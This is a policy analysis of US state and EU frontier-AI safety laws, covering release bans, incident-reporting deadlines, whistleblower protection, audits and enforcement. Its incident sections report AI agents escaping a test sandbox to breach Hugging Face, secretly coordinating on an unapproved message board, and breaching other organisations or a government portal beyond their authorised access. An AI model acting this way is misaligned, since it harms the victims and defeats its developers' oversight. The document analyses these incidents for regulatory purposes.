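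Another objection is that the tests are too noisy. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Suppose 10 models out of 200 are too dangerous to release, and a test flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 8 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about 70 percent of the blocked releases would be mistakes. If each mistake costs $200 million in delay, the mistakes cost $3.8 billion, or $475 million for each dangerous release prevented. Blocking flagged models is then worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than $475 million in expected net harm. Alder-2 would exceed that, with $1 billion in harm minus $300 million in benefits, or $700 million in net harm.

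The real figures are unknown, and the answer could be the opposite if dangers are rarer or the test is worse. Developers can also make a false alarm less damaging by retesting or starting with a restricted release. Test noise would remain a problem without a bar, because the companies rely on the same tests.

The third objection is that developers elsewhere will release equally dangerous models. New York's ban would have applied to any covered model deployed in the state, so a foreign competitor couldn't legally have sold there either. It could still have sold elsewhere, and harm from its model could reach New York. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind competitors are. If one has already released an equivalent model with open weights, withholding Alder-2 prevents little harm. If the closest competitor is six months behind, withholding Alder-2 gives software companies six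 months to fix the weaknesses it can find.

These objections rule out a broad ban with an undefined standard, at least for now, but they are much weaker against a narrow ban. A statute could prohibit a developer from deploying a model that has crossed one of the developer's own thresholds until the safeguards its framework requires are in place, and let a court stop the launch. The regulator wouldn't have to set the threshold or trust a test that the developer rejects. A company could still avoid the ban by setting its thresholds too high, so the law should also set a threshold of its own for at least one danger. The best candidate is a model's ability to help novices with known biological weapons, because several developers already use a similar threshold.

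### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies' frameworks address what happens if competitors take fewer precautions. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar exception.

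The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that helps with a cyberattack, an attacker whom Alder's filter refuses will use that model instead, and the filter will mostly inconvenience Alder's honest customers.

This works only if the competitor's model is as capable. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose Birch's filters block 80 percent of dangerous requests and Alder's block 99 percent. Alder could drop to 85 percent and still be more protective than Birch. A third company could drop to 81 percent on the same grounds. If every company has such a clause, they can all lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

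The argument is also much weaker for risks other than misuse. If Birch lets its model run unsupervised, that doesn't make it safer for Alder to do the same, because Alder-2 could still escape Alder's control. The argument partly applies to theft. An attacker gains little from stealing Alder-2 if Birch's equally capable model is free to download, but a great deal if Birch's model is badly filtered but not downloadable and he wants a copy that nobody can switch off.

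The three state laws don't prohibit competitor clauses. A company that uses one is still following its framework, and a company without one can add it and publish the new version within 30 days. The EU Code is more restrictive, because a signatory has to find the risks from its own model acceptable, and a competitor's carelessness doesn't show that they are.

A legislature that wants to allow these clauses should limit them to misuse safeguards. It should require the developer to send the regulator its evidence about the competitor's model before relaxing any safeguards, and to restore them if the competitor withdraws or fixes that model.

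## Setting up public reports and incident reports

Regulators learn most of what they know about a frontier model from the company that built it. The laws set up several channels for this information, only one of which is fully public.

| Channel | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | By launch | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule | A state office, in confidence |
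| EU model report | Around launch | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Incident report | Within hours or days | A state office or the AI Office, in confidence |
| Employee's disclosure | At any time | A manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority |

### Routine reports

A transparency report must include information about the model and a way for the public to contact the developer. The developer has to publish one only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If Alder used a model internally for a year before selling it, the public would get no report on it that year.

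The summaries of risk from internal use partly fill this gap. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. California law lets a developer pick another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. Alder could announce that it will report once a year, and the office would have to argue that this was unreasonable. New York's rule is better because a developer needs the state office's agreement to use a different schedule. The Illinois wording seems to require agreement too.

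None of the three laws defines internal use. If Alder spends months testing an unreleased model on simulated cyberattacks, it could argue that it is evaluating the model and not yet using it. A drafter can prevent this by stating that internal use includes training and evaluation.

### How soon an incident report is due

| | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
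| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

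The Illinois law, as enacted, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Some published summaries incorrectly list the deadline as 15 days.

Illinois also has the clearest starting point for the reporting deadline. Under California's wording, a company could say that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it finishes investigating. New York's law names two starting points joined by "or", but doesn't specify that the earlier one counts. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the duty applies whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the intention seems clear. But a developer that waited for a formal determination could still argue that the deadline hadn't started until then.

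California, New York and Illinois all shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer sends that report to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that handles AI. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" this rule, so a developer that had called the police might claim that it didn't also have to report to the AI office. Illinois lists the two duties separately, which makes it harder to argue that one replaces the other.

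### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI soon disclosed this publicly.

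KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI had been measuring how good its models were at hacking. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It was unclear at the time whether they had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries.

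California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

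The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply to the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was hurt. The clause on catastrophic risk is a closer match, since an autonomous cyberattack is among the listed conduct. But the natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Damage to data could count, since property includes intangible property, but there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

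The clause on deception does not require an injury. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a state could argue that the clause applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI. KQED's summary of the law omits the clause and overstates the exclusion, saying that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

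METR's investigation of the incident, published on 26 August, gives that argument a little support. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. But using an unapproved channel isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

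It is also unclear whether the models legally counted as frontier models. Outsiders can't be sure that GPT-5.6 Sol took more than 10^26 operations to train, and California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

On balance, I think California law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico for the same conclusion. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force, and under their definitions they wouldn't have required a report either.

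By contrast, the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if no one is killed or injured. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach was serious enough, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting it than in California.

If all these laws had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. These dates assume that the reporting periods started on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. That conclusion is enough for a reasonable belief, so the Illinois period would clearly have started. A company that hadn't disclosed the breach publicly could have told California that it was still investigating.

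### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August, about a month after the breach came to light, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wrote in a post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that the law should require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It described these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise the third party. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Fortune (2026).

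This was a change of emphasis from OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, which had recommended that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The new request would add duties specific to California. These duties would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which may make them easier for the company to support, but that isn't a reason to reject them.

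Monitoring deserves to be in the statute because a deadline that runs from discovery does little if a company isn't looking. As things stand, a developer with poor monitoring may learn about fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. But a duty to monitor wouldn't by itself produce any reports to the state. If Alder's monitoring showed that a model had broken into a supplier's network without hurting anyone, Alder would know about the breach and California still wouldn't. The legislature would also have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, perhaps by adding this:

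> A frontier model, including one in training or under evaluation, bypasses a third party's security controls without authorisation and gains access to that party's systems or confidential data, whether or not anyone is injured.

This covers what happened at Hugging Face. It leaves out cases where a model tries a password and fails, because officials could miss the serious reports if they received one for every failed attempt. Developers could instead count failed attempts in their quarterly summaries, so that officials could see whether the number was growing.

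The amendment should also require the developer to tell the victim. None of the three state laws requires this in its incident-reporting rules, although data breach laws may. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but a smaller company might not have noticed.

### When nobody notices for weeks

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

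If a law counted the reporting deadline from the event, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 21 June and a 15-day deadline on 3 July. OpenAI couldn't have met either one, since it didn't yet know about the access. Such a rule punishes a company for failing to detect an incident, however hard it was to detect. Once the deadline has passed, the company also has less reason to report the incident, because it is already in breach.

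If the deadline ran from discovery, a report on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had made the discovery on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline for a discovery on any day in August. These deadlines are only a comparison, because the state laws require reports to the states, not to Australia, and access to a portal that caused no injuries probably wouldn't have met their definition of an incident.

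A reporting deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident is fairer than one that runs from the incident, but it can make a long delay hard to detect. California, New York and Illinois require reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. None of them requires the date of discovery, so an official who receives a report on 10 September about an event on 18 June can't tell from those items whether the report is late.

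The form should ask for both dates. If they are more than, say, 30 days apart, the developer should have to explain why it took so long and what it has changed. That puts some pressure on companies to monitor their models without penalising them for incidents they couldn't reasonably have found sooner.

### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee may know about an incident before the company acknowledges it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a *covered employee* who discloses certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It also forbids them to use contracts to prevent these disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

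Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must update the person who raised a concern every month and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the disclosure.

California's remedies are fairly strong. Suppose Alder fires a safety researcher who wrote to the Attorney General. If she shows that her letter probably contributed to the decision, Alder must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even without the letter. She can ask a court for an order protecting her while the case continues, and the court can award her legal fees if she wins.

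The main weakness is that the law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Alder's safety researcher qualifies, but a network engineer who notices strange traffic from a test may not. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer if he reports a violation, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face may not violate SB 53. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that aren't violations, but only when covered employees make them. Extending SB 53's protection to every employee, and to contractors who work on the models, would fix this.

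SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. For incident reports, tampering with a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition in the whistleblower chapter also includes tampering that damages property, and it applies to all foundation models. This broader definition affects which employees the chapter covers, since their jobs must concern such incidents, but it doesn't make property damage reportable.

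Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower protections and added its emergency management agency to the bodies that employees can approach, but it left out the rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees. Its act also seems to contain a drafting error. The clause that keeps employees' reports out of public records refers to reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Employees might reasonably worry that their reports could become public, and the legislature could fix the error by changing the section number. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

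### Too few reports or too many

A company that reports an incident may face an investigation, lost customers and embarrassing questions. Suppose Alder expects a report to cost it $5 million. If it doesn't report, California could fine it up to $1 million, but Alder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will find out. The expected fine is therefore at most $100,000, so a company that cared only about money would not report the incident.

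It is hard to know how often this happens. KQED notes that other developers' silence doesn't mean their models have never broken out. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure was voluntary and came roughly three months after the earliest breaches. The Next Web reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

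A badly drafted amendment could cause the opposite problem, over-reporting. Suppose Alder runs a million test sessions a month, and its monitoring software flags one in a thousand as conduct that "could" bypass somebody's security. Of those 1,000 flags, perhaps five are real breaches. If the law required a report on every flag, and an official needed two hours for each, the office would need about 12 full-time staff just for Alder. If Alder checked the flags first and reported only breaches, the office would have ten hours of work a month. Alder might miss or play down one of the five, so the office should be able to ask for a sample of the flags that Alder dismissed.

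Confidentiality makes reporting less costly for the company. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, partly because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. If reporting an incident would cost Alder $5 million, and it had a 10 percent chance of being caught for not reporting, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper. If confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, the fine would have to exceed only $5 million, which is still five times California's maximum.

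But secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from confidential reports and the public from judging whether officials responded well. KQED contrasts SB 53 with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches publicly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the first report confidential and publish a short account once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after 90 days unless the office finds publication would still be dangerous.

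The state laws provide only for annual reports with "anonymized and aggregated" information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. California's Attorney General must also publish a yearly report on employees' disclosures, starting on 1 January 2027. California hasn't published any incident data so far. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists due dates through 2038 but no filed reports.

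Those annual reports may reveal little. By Epoch AI's count in May, only two companies had trained models above 10^26 FLOP, so a description of one incident could easily identify the developer, and the office might remove nearly all the detail to prevent that. A low number of incidents could mean that models were behaving well, that developers weren't looking for problems, or that the definition excluded most of what went wrong.

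### What an office needs to sort the reports

The three statutes require very little in an incident report. An official who receives one at night also needs to know whether the model is still running, whether anyone still has access to the victim's systems, whether the developer has told the victim, and whether another developer's model could do the same thing. The answers determine whether the office should call the police, warn other companies or leave the report until morning. Under the statutes, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. A better law would require an update within a week and let officials question the developer until the incident is closed.

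The office also needs a way to match reports of the same incident from different people. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July and OpenAI another on 20 July. The laws require officials to review developers' reports but say only that they "may" review the public's. Officials should at least screen every report from an organisation that says an AI model has attacked it, because the victim may be the first to notice.

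Judging these reports requires people who can read a model's logs and tell a harmless error from an attempt to escape control. New York has created a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers. Illinois also charges fees but gives the work to its emergency management agency. California's SB 53 gives the work to the state's emergency office without a similar fee. An emergency office is used to acting quickly, but it will probably have to hire or borrow technical staff.

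States could lose some of this information if developers report to the federal government instead. All three laws allow an equivalent federal reporting rule to replace their own, and California and Illinois don't require that reports under the federal rule also go to the state. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. Other states should copy New York's clause because it adds almost no work for developers and keeps the state informed of incidents.

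## Having someone other than the developer check

A state office can't tell from Alder's reports whether Alder did the work they describe. An outsider could find out, but people use the word "audit" for several different checks, and a law that requires one may leave out the others.

### Testing the model, auditing the company, judging the plan

In an *outside evaluation*, somebody who doesn't work for Alder tests the model, for example by giving Alder-2 a simulated network to attack and reporting how far it gets. In an *independent audit*, the auditor reads Alder's framework, then goes through logs, contracts and minutes to see whether the company kept its promises. In an *adequacy review*, somebody judges whether those promises were good enough.

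A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a company's framework promises only a ten-question biology quiz before each launch, and the company runs the quiz on time. An auditor will find that it complied. An outside evaluator might still find that the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen. A competent reviewer would reject the framework.

| | Outside evaluation | Independent audit | Adequacy review |
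|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Optional, but the developer must disclose what part outsiders played | None | None |
| Illinois | Optional, with the same disclosure | Every year from 2028 | None |
| EU Code | Required, with two exceptions | No private audit, but the AI Office can ask for evidence of compliance | By the AI Office |

Illinois wasn't the first state to consider an audit. SB 1047's yearly audit fell with Newsom's veto, and lawmakers removed audit duties from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act during passage. Developers don't always resist the idea, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois bill, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

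### The Illinois audit, step by step

The duty to hire an auditor every year begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Illinois's framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who arrived that week would have little to examine. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, and the first ones may not appear until 2029.

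The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. No official approves the choice of auditor, so Alder initially decides whether its auditor is competent.

Alder and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. Alder can pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a firm that earns $5 million a year advising Alder on security could also audit it. The Act also doesn't expressly bar auditors from checking their own earlier work or taking a job at Alder the week after they finish.

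The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the text is narrower. If Alder concealed a critical safety incident, the auditor might find it while checking whether Alder follows its own incident plan, but would have no express duty to check whether Alder told the state. Other legislatures can avoid this gap by writing "this Act" instead.

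Alder must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. Logs and minutes clearly count as materials, but interviews with engineers and the chance to run the model may not. If they don't, the auditor depends heavily on Alder having written its documents honestly.

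In the report, the auditor must say whether Alder "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also assess Alder's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

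Only Alder is sure to receive the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Officials have a right to ask for access, but only to the redacted version. The Attorney General could presumably seek the rest in a lawsuit. Sending officials the full report in confidence would be simpler. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from the public records law, so the legislature seems to have expected the state to hold some.

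A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A bad report carries no penalty of its own, but the developer can be penalized for breaking the framework, and the report may contain the evidence. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who overlooks or hides a problem, although ordinary contract and fraud law still applies. Alder doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor can't stop a launch.

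A developer can follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois Act only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the Act requires.

### A test that ran two days late

Suppose Alder promises in its framework to run a simulated network attack before it deploys any new model. Alder launches Alder-3 on 3 March 2028. In November the auditor finds in the test log that the attack ran from 5 to 9 March.

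The auditor first has to rule out innocent explanations. Alder may have changed its framework just before the launch, so the auditor asks for every version and the date it took effect. The log may record a repeat of an earlier test, so the auditor looks for another run on the same version of the model. Or Alder may have given the model only to outside evaluators on 3 March, which doesn't count as deployment. If none of these explanations holds up, the report could include this finding:

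> Alder's framework required a network-attack test before deployment, but Alder released the model to customers on 3 March 2028 and ran the test from 5 to 9 March. We searched the logs back to 1 December and found no earlier run on this version. Alder's launch team told us they believed the test had finished. Releasing the model before the test was a material deviation. Alder should change its release software so that nobody can launch a model until the result is on file.

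That is good evidence that Alder didn't follow its framework, which violates Illinois law. If Alder's transparency report of 3 March summarised the result of a test that hadn't happened yet, the auditor has probably found a false statement as well.

The auditor still doesn't know whether the model was dangerous. If Alder-3 did badly at the attack, the delay probably didn't harm customers, but the result is only as reliable as the test, and a reassuring result on 9 March doesn't undo the breach on 3 March. If the model did well enough to cross a threshold, Alder may also have launched without the safeguards its framework requires. The auditor can't tell from the log whether the test was any good, whether Alder would have postponed the launch after a worrying result, or whether the launch team made an honest mistake. Emails from the week of the launch might help with the last question.

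The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so another auditor might mention the late test and still conclude that Alder substantially complied. An auditor could also miss it. Suppose Alder ran 200 promised tests during the year and 10 of them were late. A random sample of 20 tests would miss all the late ones 34 percent of the time. With a sample of 60, that chance falls to about 3 percent. Auditors should therefore state how many tests they checked, and check every test that a launch depended on.

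### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, as summarised in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. An auditor in Illinois, by contrast, may never test the model directly.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines these evaluators as people or bodies that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and are free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The dependence test is probably stricter than the one in Illinois. An evaluator that earned most of its income from Alder would seem to fail this test, even if neither owned a share in the other.

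One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another model the developer has already shown to comply. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it may not need separate outside tests for each. This avoids much repeated work. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can behave differently once customers connect them to new tools.

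The other exception applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. This is sensible while there are few evaluators, but a developer could also cause the problem by offering poor terms. If Alder offers ten days of access and low pay, and bans publishing, the best evaluators may decline. Before accepting that Alder couldn't appoint anyone, a regulator should ask to see Alder's offers and the reasons people gave for refusing them.

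Companies and researchers argued over these terms while the Code was in draft. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to a draft that let evaluators request engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It argued that developers normally gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. The final Code still calls for outside testing, with the two exceptions.

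### Private verifiers with a state's approval

Some legislators want the state to license or designate private bodies, called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), to assess AI models. Fathom (2026), which promotes the idea, describes IVOs as "independent, expert-led bodies that verify whether AI systems meet safety standards". An IVO can combine outside evaluation with an adequacy review because it measures the model against a standard that the developer didn't write.

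Virginia has no IVOs yet. The bill as introduced would have had the state's information technology agency license them, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. The law that passed only requires a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must consider whether anyone can measure the risks well enough and what a scheme would cost the state.

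Two company blogs give conflicting accounts of Connecticut's SB 5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Connecticut Passes First US Law Requiring Independent AI Model Verification* describes a requirement for outside verification, with up to five approved verifiers, while AI CERTs describes a pilot programme. A drafter who wants to copy Connecticut should therefore start from the text of the Act.

### What California's two new laws do

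On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813 is California's IVO law. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The criteria must address expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The agency must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law expressly doesn't require anyone to use an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

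An early version of the law would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and if a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is an improvement, because a certificate that protected a company in court would have been worth a lot of money, and the certifier with the lowest standards could have sold the most. But developers now have less reason to hire an IVO.

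AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs for compliance with state law without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors:

- They can't audit a system or process that they materially helped to design or run.
- They can't assign someone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months.
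- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company until it is over.
- Their reports must describe gaps in the evidence or access they had.
- They must keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years.

Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their profession's rules. Auditors register mostly by supplying information, without taking an exam, and registration isn't a state endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, which would have done more to stop them from going easy on a future employer.

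California has regulated auditors through AB 1405 but doesn't require its frontier developers to hire them. Illinois requires an audit but has few rules about who does it. A legislature starting now could combine Illinois's audit requirement with AB 1405's rules on independence.

### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Governments also test models themselves. The UK's AISI has no legal right to access models, so it tests those that developers agree to provide. These can include models that most customers can't get, such as Mythos Preview. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. Government testers can consult colleagues with secret knowledge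 of weapons, which private evaluators usually can't do, but neither body can block a release.

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could see training runs, abandoned tests and months of internal use, which they can't see if they receive only the finished model.

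How useful the pledges are will depend on their terms, including who can dismiss the evaluators, which systems they can access, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. A pledge to give evaluators access doesn't by itself let them block a launch, and the company can withdraw it. But if Anthropic wrote the pledge into its framework under SB 53, California could sue the company for breaking it while it was in force.

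### Four objections to relying on outsiders

Developers pay their own auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Perhaps only two companies are over the compute threshold, so an auditor who offended one of them might lose half its possible clients. Banning payments that depend on the result doesn't solve this. A state could instead assign an auditor from an approved list and charge the developer for it, much as Illinois already charges developers for running the Act. Supporters of outside audits often point to finance. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". That's fair, but the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while also selling Enron consulting.

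There are also few qualified people. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". The shortage is a bigger problem for outside evaluation than for audits, because an auditor checking whether a test came before a launch mostly needs skill with records and help from a few specialists. A firm that expects yearly work also has a reason to train people, so the duty should increase the supply. The European think tank interface proposed that the AI Office accredit and oversee evaluators, partly so that developers would trust them with sensitive information.

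At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without them would lead to audits of uneven quality. This objection applies strongly to adequacy reviews, because experts disagree about how safe is safe enough, but much less to compliance audits, which use the developer's own framework as the standard. Compliance auditors still need agreed methods for sampling records and weighing evidence, many of which they can take from accounting. If the framework is vague, though, even a good auditor will find it as hard as an inspector would to identify a breach of a commitment such as "appropriate protections".

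Finally, each additional outsider with access increases the risk of a leaked secret or a lost laptop. On-site reading and limits on copying reduce that risk but make it harder for an auditor to prove what it saw. The two states' rules could also conflict. An auditor who did one audit for both would have to keep its supporting documents for 10 years under California's AB 1405, while Illinois would let Alder forbid it to take copies away. Alder could keep a sealed set of the documents on its own premises that only the auditor can open, if California's agency accepted that as the auditor's copy.

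## Enforcing the duties

An auditor who finds that Alder released a model before testing it can put the finding in a report but can't punish Alder. Only public officials can do that, and their powers vary widely between laws.

### Enforcers and their powers

| | Who enforces the law | Maximum penalty | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53's penalty clause |
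| New York | The Attorney General, by suing, with a new office to run the scheme | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The office can write rules and keeps a register |
| Illinois | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Access to redacted audit reports |
| EU | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Demanding documents, testing models, restricting or recalling them |

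SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can collect it. A customer or campaign group that catches Alder violating its safety framework can complain to the state, but it can't sue for the penalty.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The article identifies the new office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. The state can take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson wouldn't give details. Governor Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. That gives New York specialists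 who can judge the quality of a framework, which California and Illinois lack. If they find a framework too weak, though, the Attorney General can sue only if the company has broken a rule or a promise. DIGIT could write a rule that weak frameworks would violate, if its rulemaking power extends that far.

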